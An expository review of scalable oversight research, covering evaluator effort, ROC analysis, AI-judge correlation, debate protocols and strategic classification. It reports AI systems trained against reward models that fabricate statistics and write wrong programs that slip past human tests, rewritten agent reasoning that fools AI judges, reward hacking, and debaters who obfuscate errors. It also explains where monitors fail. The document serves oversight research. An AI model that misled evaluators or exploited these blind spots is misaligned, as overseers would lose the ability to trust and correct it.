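# How Much Evaluator Effort Buys How Much Resistance to Manipulative AI Outputs

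## Evaluator effort, manipulation and the possible shapes of the return

Developers of AI systems depend on evaluators, the people or other AI models that decide whether to accept an output as correct. Their verdicts are used in test scores and training, and often determine whether anyone acts on the output. Evaluators make mistakes, and some outputs cause mistakes by looking better than they are. A natural response is to have evaluators put in more effort. How much this helps can partly be calculated, and the result depends heavily on what the extra effort consists of and whether the system being evaluated has had a chance to adapt to the evaluator.

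In the reading task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), each evaluator received a passage, a question with two possible answers, and an AI model's choice between them with an argument in its favour. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or a bit under 4,000 words, which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. One question concerned the redirection of funds in connection with open-access journals. The model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more money, and supported it with fabricated statistics about the economic benefits of open access. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason. No one had told the model to mislead. The researchers had trained it to score well with a reward model, a program that imitates human ratings,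 and after that training people accepted more of its wrong answers.

### Effort and error rates

An output is manipulative here if it raises the evaluator's approval without being more correct, whether or not anyone intended that. Evaluator effort is the resources put into a judgment. In the case above the scarce resource was time, but effort can also mean looking at more items, judging the same item repeatedly, adding evaluators, hiring experts, or giving the evaluator assistance such as a search engine or a second model's critique. For an AI evaluator it can mean computation, usually longer reasoning. These forms of effort are poor substitutes for each other. Ten more minutes might let an evaluator find the paragraph that refutes the answer, while three more evaluators with three minutes each may all skip it.

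The basic measure of failure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts as correct. Recall is the share of correct outputs that it accepts. The manipulation effect is the rise in the false positive rate when wrong outputs are manipulative rather than plain, stated either in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows why the choice matters. It took records of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites and rewrote only the agents' stated reasoning, leaving their actions and the screenshots unchanged. The rewriting raised the false positive rate of one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, by 7.8 points and that of another, o4-mini, by 7.5. The relative rises were 50% and 117%, which implies starting rates of roughly 16% and 6%. The relative figures alone make o4-mini look like the weaker judge, though it accepted fewer wrong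 outputs both before and after the manipulation.

### Strictness and discrimination

An evaluator who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero but is useless. So false positives can fall because the evaluator has become better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, or only because they have become less willing to accept any output.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate an evaluator's strictness from their ability to discriminate between correct and wrong outputs. One common measure of discrimination, d′, converts recall and the false positive rate to z-scores (distances from the mean of a normal curve) and subtracts the second from the first. Suppose Ana accepts 84% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones, Ben 69% and 31%, and Chloe 50% and 16%. All three have a d′ of about 1. Chloe looks three times as resistant as Ana if we count only false positives,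 but the difference comes entirely from her being stricter, which also makes her reject more correct outputs. Plotting recall against the false positive rate at every level of strictness gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Becoming stricter moves an evaluator along the curve, while becoming more discriminating raises the curve.

This problem arises in current research on misinformation. *Bad News* is a browser game in which players learn the tricks of fake news by spreading it, and early studies found that players afterwards rated fake headlines as less reliable. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, describe an earlier ROC re-analysis of those studies. In all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false. One of the exceptions was an Indian study that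 used different headlines before and after the game, without swapping the sets between participants. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants, this time swapping the sets, and found no improvement in players' ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

AI judges seem to have the same problem. In *Gaming the Judge*, manipulation flipped up to 30–40% fewer verdicts when the judge was warned against the agent's reasoning or not shown it, but recall fell by 10–20 points. The paper interprets such defences as mostly adjusting strictness, which is plausible, but settling it would take a full ROC curve for each judge.

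Plain accuracy has a different defect, because it depends on how often the AI is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine an evaluator who believes whatever the AI says. On a sample of school maths problems, the model they tried chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this evaluator would be more than 90% accurate despite a false positive rate of 100%. They propose having the AI argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in another, then taking the difference between the log probabilities the evaluator gives to each, so that an evaluator who believes everything scores zero. If the evaluator gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the AI argues for it, and the false answer 0.6 when the AI argues for that, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29.

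### Four shapes of return

Suppose each check of a wrong output catches the error with probability p, and that checks are independent, so a miss on one check doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. The error then survives n checks with probability (1−p)^n. If p is 0.3 (all figures in this model are illustrative), the probability of survival is 70% after one check, 17% after five and 3% after ten. The first check lowers the probability of survival by 30 percentage points and the tenth by about one. Returns therefore diminish in percentage points, although each check removes the same proportion, 30%, of the remaining probability.

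If a share b of errors is invisible to every check, survival becomes b + (1−b)(1−p)^n, which can never fall below b, so resistance has a ceiling. If each check also has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a correct output, and one alarm is enough for rejection, recall is 0.95^n.

| Checks | Errors surviving, no blind spot | Errors surviving, b = 0.2 | Recall with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
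| 1 | 70% | 76% | 95% |
| 5 | 17% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 3% | 22% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 20% | 36% |

With the blind spot, going from ten checks to twenty reduces error by about two points and lowers recall by 24 points. But a different kind of check may not have the same blind spot. An evaluator could reread the model's argument about open-access journals twenty times without discovering that the evidence is invented, while one search of the passage for the supposed quotation might expose it. More of the same effort raises n, whereas expertise and assistance may raise p or lower b, so it makes little sense to add up hours across different forms of effort.

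Majority voting gives a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the classic result, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785: if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, larger majorities are more reliable, and their reliability approaches certainty. Below one half the same arithmetic runs backwards. Voters who are each right 60% of the time reach about 75% with eleven votes and 98% with 101. Voters who are right 40% of the time fall to about 25%, and then to 2%. (These too are illustrations, and they lean heavily on independence.)

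Manipulation can push voters across that line. Say evaluators reject 60% of honest mistakes and 40% of manipulative wrong outputs. Manipulation then raises a single evaluator's false positive rate by 20 points, from 40% to 60%, and an eleven-person panel's by 50 points, from 25% to 75%. The larger panel catches more honest mistakes but fewer manipulative outputs, and a test made up mostly of honest mistakes would hide this. If one wrong output in five is manipulative, the overall rate of correct rejections rises from 56% with one voter to 65% with eleven. As the panel grows further, that rate approaches 80%, while the panel approves nearly all the manipulative outputs.

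The 80% limit is a case of a more general result. Real voters share evidence and habits of thought, so they tend to err together. In the encyclopedia's more realistic theorem, the accuracy of a large majority converges on the probability that the shared evidence points the right way (plus half the probability that it points neither way). *Odds Law* (2026) gives the same limit as a minimum error rate, equal to the probability that shared circumstances push the average voter's chance of being right below one half. If shared factors add noise but never push that chance below one half, voting still converges on the truth, only more slowly.

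AI judges often make the same mistakes, which limits how much adding more of them helps. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label how one sentence in a pair bears on the other, and compared their labels with the majority label of 100 people. The panel's votes were about as concentrated as those of 2.2 independent judges would be. When Kohli varied the panel's size, judges six to nine together added only about 0.2 of an effective vote. On the main dataset, all nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. Nobody had written these items to deceive, so shared mistakes limited the panel even without manipulation. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates a much wider range for this limit. If agents are each 80% accurate and their errors are correlated to a degree typical of open-weight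 models from different families, an infinitely large committee would still have 21–90% of a single agent's error.

Time has a threshold of its own. In simple laboratory tasks, Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes a curve that starts at chance, rises once the person has had enough time to make an informed choice, and then flattens. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, a study of language processing, uses a standard formula for it:

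d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t−δ))) for t > δ, and 0 before that.

Here δ is the moment when useful information first becomes available, β is the speed of improvement after it, and λ is the best performance the person reaches. A single curve therefore has a threshold, diminishing returns and a ceiling, and an experiment's result depends on where along the curve it falls. In one of Heitz's examples, people had between 200 and 700 milliseconds to name the middle letter in a string such as HHSHH. Those with high and low working memory both began near chance and seemed to end at the same accuracy, but those with high working memory got there faster. A single deadline in the middle would have shown the gap but not that more time closes it. Heitz says that describing the curve takes at least three time limits. Many studies of evaluators have only one or two levels of effort, which can show at most the direction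 of the effect. Spending minutes on a misleading argument is also quite different from spending milliseconds on letters that aren't meant to deceive, so the curve can suggest what to look for in studies of evaluators but can't predict their results.

Finally, effort can make evaluators more likely to believe false claims. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to judge recent news articles and encouraged a random group to search online first. In the first experiment, that group was 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true, a relative rise of 19%. In a second experiment, people judged the same article before and after searching. Among those shown a false article, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called it false or misleading switched to true, while 5.8% of those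 who had called it true switched the other way. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources, which often repeat the false story. Searching also raised belief in true stories from low-quality outlets, so some of the change may come from a greater willingness to rate articles as true rather than a reduced ability to tell true from false.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found something similar with an AI judge. In consultancy, where the judge could question a lone adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer, truth had less of an advantage than when the judge only read one argument. The extra interaction apparently gave the adviser more room to persuade, though the demonstration was small, with 100 questions and one judge model.

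### Manipulators that adapt

So far p and b have been constants. That is reasonable for a fixed manipulator, whose outputs don't depend on how the evaluator checks them. An adaptive manipulator's outputs come from selection or training against the evaluator's verdicts or something that resembles them.

Wen and colleagues' programming task has both. Evaluators could write and run their own tests on a model's program. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The researchers then trained the model with a reward for passing two simple tests, chosen to resemble the ones people write. Afterwards, some of its wrong programs passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests. These findings come from the researchers' reading of individual cases, so they show that wrong programs can escape detection this way, but not how often. In the formula's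 terms, training moved errors from the share that tests can catch into b.

Even selection without any learning has some of this effect. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that keep generating answers until one passes an imperfect checker. Retrying does not lower the checker's false positive rate. Suppose a model is wrong on 70% of its attempts, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. With a single attempt, the chance of an accepted wrong answer is 7%. If the model may retry until something passes, and every attempt has the same odds, the chance rises to 19%, even though the checker's effort per attempt is unchanged.

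A system in training can also learn which errors get past the evaluator. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers in AI training, notes that almost all published error rates for them come from fixed sets of outputs. Random checker errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the system can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. The review suggests that tests on fixed outputs may understate how much a system in training can exploit, though nobody has measured this directly. A better evaluator does seem to resist exploitation for longer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained against a weak AI judge improved on an outside benchmark and then got worse, while one trained against a stronger judge was still improving when the experiment ended. It is unknown whether the second model would also have got worse with more training.

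## Theory of debate and the number of checks a judge needs

Suppose an AI's answer rests on a million steps of reasoning, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks steps at random must check half of them for an even chance of finding the error. But if a second AI has been through the same steps and can name the wrong one, the judge needs to check only that step. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge. In theory, doubling the amount of reasoning adds only one bit to what the judge has to read. The theorems assume idealised judges and debaters, though, and most of what could go wrong in practice would come from those assumptions failing to hold.

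### One disputed step

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AIs on a zero-sum game. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them said the most true and useful things.

Their prime-counting example shows how debate can help a weak judge. Alice, the first debater, says how many prime numbers there are below some large number x and below x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and so on until they disagree about a single number. For a range of about a million numbers, this takes 20 rounds. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality. The same halving works for a long simulation, where the dispute shrinks to a single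 step.

A judge working alone can settle only questions that have a quick method of solution. With one AI supplying solutions, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues proved that with two debaters and enough rounds, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows as a polynomial in the length of the question, however long the computation takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns is one such problem.

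The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly. For real debaters, the proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test in each setting.

### What the honest side must compute

Bob can say which half of the count is wrong only if he can count the primes himself. The 2018 theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so he always can, but real AIs have limited computing power. If refuting a lie took a thousand times more computation than constructing it, the liar would usually win, and training on the results would reward lying.

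*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the number of human judgments stays constant however long the task is. Alice carries out a task of T steps, some of which call for human judgment, and writes down every step. Bob carries it out too, compares his record with hers, and points to a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The judge checks only that step. An honest debater on either side needs on the order of T log T operations, or roughly 20 million for a million steps if we ignore constants.

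This holds even if the dishonest debater, Alice, has unlimited computing power. She can choose where to put the error, but a false record must differ from the true one somewhere, and Bob can find that place by doing the work once.

In the protocol's cross-examination, the judge can read selected parts of the record, and each participant can question fresh copies of the debaters. A fresh copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor its answer to the point under attack. With language models, a fresh copy is easy to create by removing the earlier messages from the model's input.

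Classical results in complexity theory let a weak verifier check a single powerful prover, but only when the task has an exact mathematical description. Whether a contract clause is clear, or a study is badly flawed, depends on human judgment, which the theory has to treat as a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the classical theorems become false once computations can consult a black box, and they restore efficient checking by having two provers, the debaters, compete.

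### Counting what the judge reads

The number of human judgments, even if constant, doesn't determine how much of the debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this with debate query complexity. For a yes-or-no function f of an n-bit question x, the debate query complexity DQC(f) is the smallest number of bits ℓ for which some debate lets a judge who reads at most ℓ bits always reach the right verdict, provided the honest side plays well. The judge can read bits of the question or of the debate, and can choose each one based on the bits already read. Unread parts of the debate don't count toward ℓ.

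The main upper bound uses circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns two bits into one (an AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1). If a circuit with s gates computes f, then

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(s) + 3.

The proof is short enough to give in full. Alice argues that f(x) = 0 and Bob that f(x) = 1.

1. Alice writes down a value for every gate, s bits in all.
2. Bob names one gate. It should be a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or the final gate if Alice has written 1 there. Naming one gate out of s takes log₂(s) bits.
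3. The judge reads Bob's choice, which costs log₂(s) queries.
4. The judge reads Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which costs three more. If an input is part of the question, the judge reads it from the question itself.
5. The judge rules for Bob if the value doesn't follow from the inputs, or if Bob named the final gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

If f(x) is 0, an honest Alice writes the true values. Every gate then follows from its inputs and the final value is 0, so Bob has no error to point to. If f(x) is 1, a dishonest Alice has to write 0 at the final gate, because Bob would point to a 1 there. Some gate must then not follow from its inputs. Alice can't change the question's bits, so if every gate did follow, each value would be true, from the first gates up to the final one, which would be 1. Bob finds the faulty gate by running the circuit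 himself.

A circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰) therefore needs 20 + 3 = 23 queries, and one of about a trillion (2⁴⁰) needs 43. Each doubling of the computation adds one bit for the judge to read. Of the 23 bits, the judge uses 20 only to find where to look. A human judge would likewise follow a pointer to one small piece of reasoning and check it.

The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on those already read, has one possible first location, two possible second ones, four possible third ones and so on, which makes 2^ℓ − 1 across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of the question's n bits, all n must be among those locations, since otherwise changing a bit the judge never reads could change the correct answer without changing the verdict. So ℓ must be at least about log₂(n), or 20 for a question of a million bits. Allowing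 the judge to pick locations at random and to be wrong a third of the time lowers the bound by only three bits.

The paper's main theorem is that debates in which the judge makes O(log n) queries can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the solver use a polynomial-size reference table that depends on the question's length but not its content. The 2018 result gives every PSPACE problem a debate with a reasonably fast judge, but that judge may have to read the whole debate. To reduce the reading, Alice also writes out every step of the judge's computation, and Bob names a faulty step. If the original judge's circuit has n^c gates, the new judge reads only c·log₂(n) + 3 bits. Conversely, a judge who reads a·log₂(n) bits can look at only about n^a locations across all possible debates. The judge's whole procedure therefore fits into a polynomial-size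 table, and the debate needs only polynomially many rounds, so the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

The upper bound on the number of queries a judge needs depends on the size of the original judge's circuit. For a question of n = one million bits, the bound is 43 queries if the circuit has n² gates and 63 if it has n³, both of which are still very small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues oversimplify when they conclude that such a question needs only around 20 queries regardless of how complex the problem is, because 20 is the logarithm of the size of the question, not of the circuit.

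In this model, a judge needs only enough effort to follow the pointer and check one step. The verdict is then certain, and reading more adds nothing. Nobody has shown that debates between real language models scale this way, and the paper lists that as an open question.

### An able opponent and checkable steps

The certainty depends on Bob. Let h be the chance that he names a faulty step when there is one, and e the chance that the judge then wrongly accepts it. If nobody else catches the error, the false positive rate is

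1 − h(1 − e).

If h is 90% and e is 1% (illustrative figures), the judge accepts 10.9% of wrong answers. A perfect judge would still accept 10%. A more careful judge can reduce e but can't raise h, so a weak opponent limits how much resistance the judge's care can provide.

Irving and colleagues want debaters of matched strength, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using the same model for both sides matches them at the start. But training could still fall into a cycle where both debaters learn to be honest and lose the skill of spotting lies for lack of practice, after which one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

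The judge must also be able to check each step in isolation. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters could narrow the dispute to one inference, and the judge might be able to see that it is valid without knowing what half the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this uncomfortable, and it isn't obvious that people are good at checking such inferences.

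Other kinds of reasoning don't break into steps so easily. A judgment may depend on weighing many pieces of evidence, some of which share a source, so a judge who checks each piece still learns little about their combined weight. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on the risks of having AIs do alignment research, argues that existing debate protocols may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Some AI computations may also be quick to run but have no record of practical length that a human could check, and the doubly-efficient protocols don't cover those.

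### A judge who makes mistakes

The theorem about 23 queries assumes that the judge reads every bit correctly. The table gives the chance of at least one wrong reading if each reading has a fixed probability of being wrong, independently of the others. In the last column, the judge reads each bit three times and goes with the majority, for a total of 69 readings.

| Error rate per reading | 23 queries | 43 queries | 23 queries, majority of three |
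|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 4.2% | 0.007% |
| 1% | 21% | 35% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 69% | 89% | 15% |

For the judge to have a 99% chance of answering 23 queries without an error, its error rate must be no higher than about one in 2,300.

Noise raises the false positive rate more than it reduces recall. If Alice is honest, misreading Bob's pointer does no harm, because the judge checks another gate that is also correct. Only errors in the last three bits can make her lose, so with a 1% error rate she loses at most 3% of the time. If she is lying and has a single faulty gate, any misreading of the pointer sends the judge to a gate that looks correct, and she can win up to 21% of the time.

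In practice a computer would follow the pointer, and the human would judge only one step. Errors then don't accumulate with the length of the computation. The result depends on how often the judge is wrong about the disputed step, and measuring that requires experiments with real judges.

Repetition works well when errors are independent. With a 5% error rate, reading each bit five times instead of three cuts the chance of a wrong reading from 15% to under 3%. The 2023 theory includes a more realistic version of this remedy for cases where people disagree. In one example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of raters would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the judge polls raters on that study, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her prediction.

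Randomness creates a loophole, which Irving and colleagues had already noticed. Alice could choose the outcome of every random event so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues close this loophole by having both debaters contribute to each random draw, so that neither controls it.

The number of queries the polling needs depends on a number K, which measures how far small errors in the answers can shift the conclusion. If the probability of each answer moves by at most δ, the probability of the final verdict moves by at most Kδ. The number of queries grows with K² but not with the length of the task. Even with K equal to 1, the protocol as printed polls about 20 million times. A practical version could presumably use far fewer, since the constants were chosen to make a proof work. The theorem guarantees only that the honest side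 wins at least 60% of the time. Running the whole debate 101 times and taking the majority would raise that to about 98%, by the voting arithmetic in the previous section.

None of this helps when most raters make the same mistake about a step, because more votes then make the wrong verdict more likely. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) makes the same distinction, arguing that enough sampling can overcome noise but the design of the debate has to withstand systematic error. People do make systematic errors. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues raise a similar concern about human evaluators in *Confirmation Bias*.

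A capable liar makes this much worse. Suppose a judge is wrong about one gate in 1,000, and always about the same ones. Its average error rate is 0.1%, which looks excellent in the table, but a circuit of a million gates has about 1,000 gates that it misjudges. Alice needs only one of them that can flip the answer. If she puts her error there, Bob can point to it and still lose. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts a similar pattern from training in general, with mistakes ending up where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. We would therefore learn very little about how such a judge performs in a debate by testing it on randomly chosen steps.

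Irving and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of judge ability, only the debaters' abilities limit how well debate works, and that the question is whether people are above that threshold. They propose remedies such as majority votes, giving more weight to better judges, and identifying the questions on which nobody judges well. One open problem in the 2023 paper was whether debate can work with a judge who is reliably wrong about some questions.

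### Obfuscated arguments

So far Bob has been able to find the error by redoing the work, but this requires Alice to write out her entire argument in steps that a human could check, which may be far too long. The halving game avoids that by expanding only the disputed part, but it has a different problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 after running debates between people about physics. In what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither knows where the error is.

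*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the obfuscation problem with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. Fast tests show that x isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one interval, but finding out which one would mean factoring x. When he guesses an interval, she divides it into smaller ones and makes the same claim about those.

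If an argument has 1,000 steps and a single error that neither side can locate, Bob has to guess which half is faulty ten times in a row, and he succeeds in about one debate in 1,000. If the judge ignores Bob and checks 23 steps at random, the chance of finding the error is 2.3%. The judge needs 500 checks for an even chance. The judge's workload is again proportional to the argument's length rather than to its logarithm.

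The judge also can't side with Bob whenever he says there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could then get any long, correct argument rejected by saying the same. Any step the judge checks will look fine whether or not the argument contains a mistake. Ignoring the complaint would let obfuscated lies through, so choosing between these policies only makes the judge more or less strict.

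### Prover-estimator debate

In the 2025 protocol, Alice, now the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, now the estimator, only has to give a probability that each subclaim is true, instead of finding the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. She earns points in proportion to the size of his error, but only if she gets its direction right. In the last round a human judges directly.

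In the obfuscated case, one of the q subclaims is false, and Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Alice doesn't know which one it is either, so under the new rules she can't reliably pick a subclaim where his estimate is far off, and she earns very little. Her trick worked under the old rules because Bob had to find the error, even though she couldn't find it herself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator who holds her to a low score on average, using computation that is modest relative to hers. For an honest prover to do well, more has to be true. She must be able to answer every subquestion that her argument raises. Her argument must also be stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability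 ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. (The first version of the paper defined this differently and had an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrects.)

Stability determines how many debates are needed. With q subclaims per claim and d rounds, picking subclaims at random catches an error about once in q^d debates. The new protocol needs on the order of ρ^d. Suppose every claim rests on a majority of five subclaims, all of them true. Overturning the majority takes three errors, so ρ is 5/3. Over eight rounds, that means about 60 debates instead of 390,625, ignoring constants. If the conclusion needs all five subclaims, as a step in a mathematical proof might, a single error overturns it, so ρ is 5 and the advantage disappears.

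An honest argument that fails these conditions tends to lose, which lowers recall but leaves the protection against dishonest provers intact. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, so it is unclear how much recall would fall. The guarantee also applies to averages over many questions, so a judge could still be wrong about any one of them. It also treats the human verdict in the last round as the truth, so systematic error is still a problem.

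Bob's extra computation grows roughly as 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims. That is a factor of about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so each claim has to split into only a few parts. The proof also does not give a practical way to build a good enough estimator. It shows that one exists by constructing it step by step, but each step requires the true answers, which are unavailable for the questions that debate is meant to settle. Training would have to find such an estimator some other way.

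## Theory of strategic behaviour: examples needed to learn a test, checks needed to deter gaming

In debate, an opposing AI does most of the searching for errors. An evaluator without such an opponent can put effort into studying more labelled examples before judging anything, or into checking more of the outputs that arrive. Computer scientists and economists have calculated how much each helps against people who game a test. The number of examples needed grows slowly with the number of tricks available, as long as the evaluator knows the tricks. Extra checks may not change anyone's behaviour until the amount of checking reaches a threshold.

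### Loan applicants who adapt

A lender wants a rule that separates applicants who will repay from those who won't, using features such as income and credit score. It learns the rule from past applicants whose outcomes it knows. Once new applicants know the rule, some open another credit card or move money between accounts, which improves their features without making them more likely to repay. Strategic classification is the study of rules that still work after people respond to them in this way.

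Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, describe the possible responses with a manipulation graph. Each possible set of features is a point, and an arrow from x to x′ means that an applicant with features x can present as x′. At most k arrows leave each point, so an applicant has at most k alterations to choose from. If the rule accepts an applicant's true features, the applicant changes nothing. Otherwise the applicant moves to a point that the rule accepts, if any arrow leads to one. The strategic loss is 1 if the verdict after any move is wrong and 0 if it is right, and moving doesn't change which verdict is right.

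To turn away someone who won't repay, the rule therefore has to reject up to k+1 points. Suppose, for illustration, that it wrongly accepts each such point independently with a probability of 1%. Its false positive rate is then 1% if applicants can't alter anything, 10.5% if they have ten possible alterations and over 99.9% if they have 1,000.

A rule that stays accurate under gaming may need a cutoff above the true standard. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (Lechner and Urner, 2022) gives an example in which applicants have scores from 1 to 4, those with at least 3 deserve acceptance, and everyone can game the test to raise their score by one point. A cutoff of 3 admits undeserving applicants who raise their score from 2. A cutoff of 4 classifies everyone correctly, but only because deserving applicants with a 3 also game the test.

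### Why the requirement grows with log k

A learner needs more examples when it chooses from a more flexible set of rules. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest group of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Cut-offs on a single score have d = 1 because they can accept or reject any one applicant, but can never accept the lower-scoring of two applicants and reject the higher. If there is no gaming and some rule in the set is perfect, a learner needs on the order of d/ε examples to bring its error below ε. For d = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is about 200 examples, ignoring constants.

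Gaming makes the rules more flexible, and a counting argument by Cohen and colleagues limits by how much:

1. The verdict on an applicant depends on the rule's labels for at most k+1 points: the applicant's own and those within reach. The verdicts on m applicants therefore depend on at most m(k+1) labels.
2. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, rules with VC dimension d can produce at most (eN/d)^d different patterns of labels on N points, where e is about 2.718 and N is at least d. Here that gives at most (em(k+1)/d)^d patterns.
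3. Labelling m applicants in every possible way takes 2^m patterns, so it requires 2^m ≤ (em(k+1)/d)^d.
4. The left side eventually outgrows the right. Taking logarithms gives m ≤ d log₂(em(k+1)/d), which holds only up to some m on the order of d log k.

With d = 10, the inequality fails beyond 78 applicants if k is 10, and beyond 153 if k is 1,000. That largest m is a limit on the VC dimension of the rules after gaming. Putting d log k in place of d gives a sample requirement of roughly

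(d log k)/ε.

With natural logarithms and no constants, this comes to about 460 examples for k = 10 and 1,380 for k = 1,000, so a hundred times as many tricks requires only three times as many examples.

The exact bounds are a little looser. Cohen and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to [d log(kd) log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)]/ε is always enough, where δ is the acceptable chance of drawing an unlucky sample. For some sets of rules, at least [d log k + log(1/δ)]/ε examples are necessary, again up to a constant. Leaving out constants and the δ terms, raising k from 10 to 1,000 doubles the upper bound from about 2,760 to 5,520 and triples the lower bound.

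The proof of the lower bound shows where the extra flexibility comes from. Suppose three applicants each have eight possible alterations, numbered 0 to 7, and there are eight rules with the same numbers. The binary digits of a rule's number determine which applicants it can accept. Rule 5 is 101, so it accepts alteration 5 from the first and third applicants and nothing else. No two rules accept the same point, so the set has a VC dimension of 1. But an applicant needs only one acceptable alteration, so after gaming the eight rules produce all eight patterns of verdicts on the three applicants. With 1,024 alterations, the same construction works for ten applicants.

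These figures assume that some rule in the set is perfect even after gaming. If none is, ε² replaces ε, which raises the lower bounds to about 9,200 and 27,600. The learner then only gets close to the best available rule, which may be poor. If a defaulter can show the lender any features that a good borrower can, any rule that accepts the good borrower also accepts the defaulter. More examples can't fix this, so the lender needs a feature that is harder to fake.

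### Unknown manipulations

So far the lender has known every alteration each training applicant could make. Cohen and colleagues also study a lender who knows only that the true manipulation graph is one of a finite list 𝒢. For each training applicant, the lender rejects the applicant's true features, accepts all others and sees where the applicant moves, which reveals one random alteration. The lender then looks for a rule and a graph that fit the data, choosing the graph with the fewest arrows because a graph with far too many would also fit the observed moves.

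The upper bound becomes roughly (d log k + k log|𝒢|)/ε, so it now includes a term proportional to the number of tricks, k, rather than depending only on log k. With 1,000 candidate graphs, the new term adds about 1,380 examples for k = 10 and 138,000 for k = 1,000. The factor k could be a weakness of the method, since the corresponding lower bound includes log|𝒢| without it.

What the learner sees also matters a great deal. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) assumes that each applicant has a personal limit on how far they can move, which the lender doesn't know. If the lender sees an applicant's true features before choosing a rule, it can sort the remaining rules by how far this applicant would have to move to pass, and use the median one. If a deserving applicant fails, the median rule was out of their reach. The correct rule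 must have been within reach, so the median rule and every rule at least as far away are wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half the remaining rules, so about 20 mistakes reduce a million rules to one.

The table gives the order of magnitude for a million rules and ε = 0.05, without constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

| What the lender sees | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| True features before choosing a rule, altered ones after | 280 |
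| Both, but only after choosing a rule | 3,800 |
| Altered features only | 20 million for methods that learn only from mistakes; the best possible is unknown |
| Neither | 20 million |

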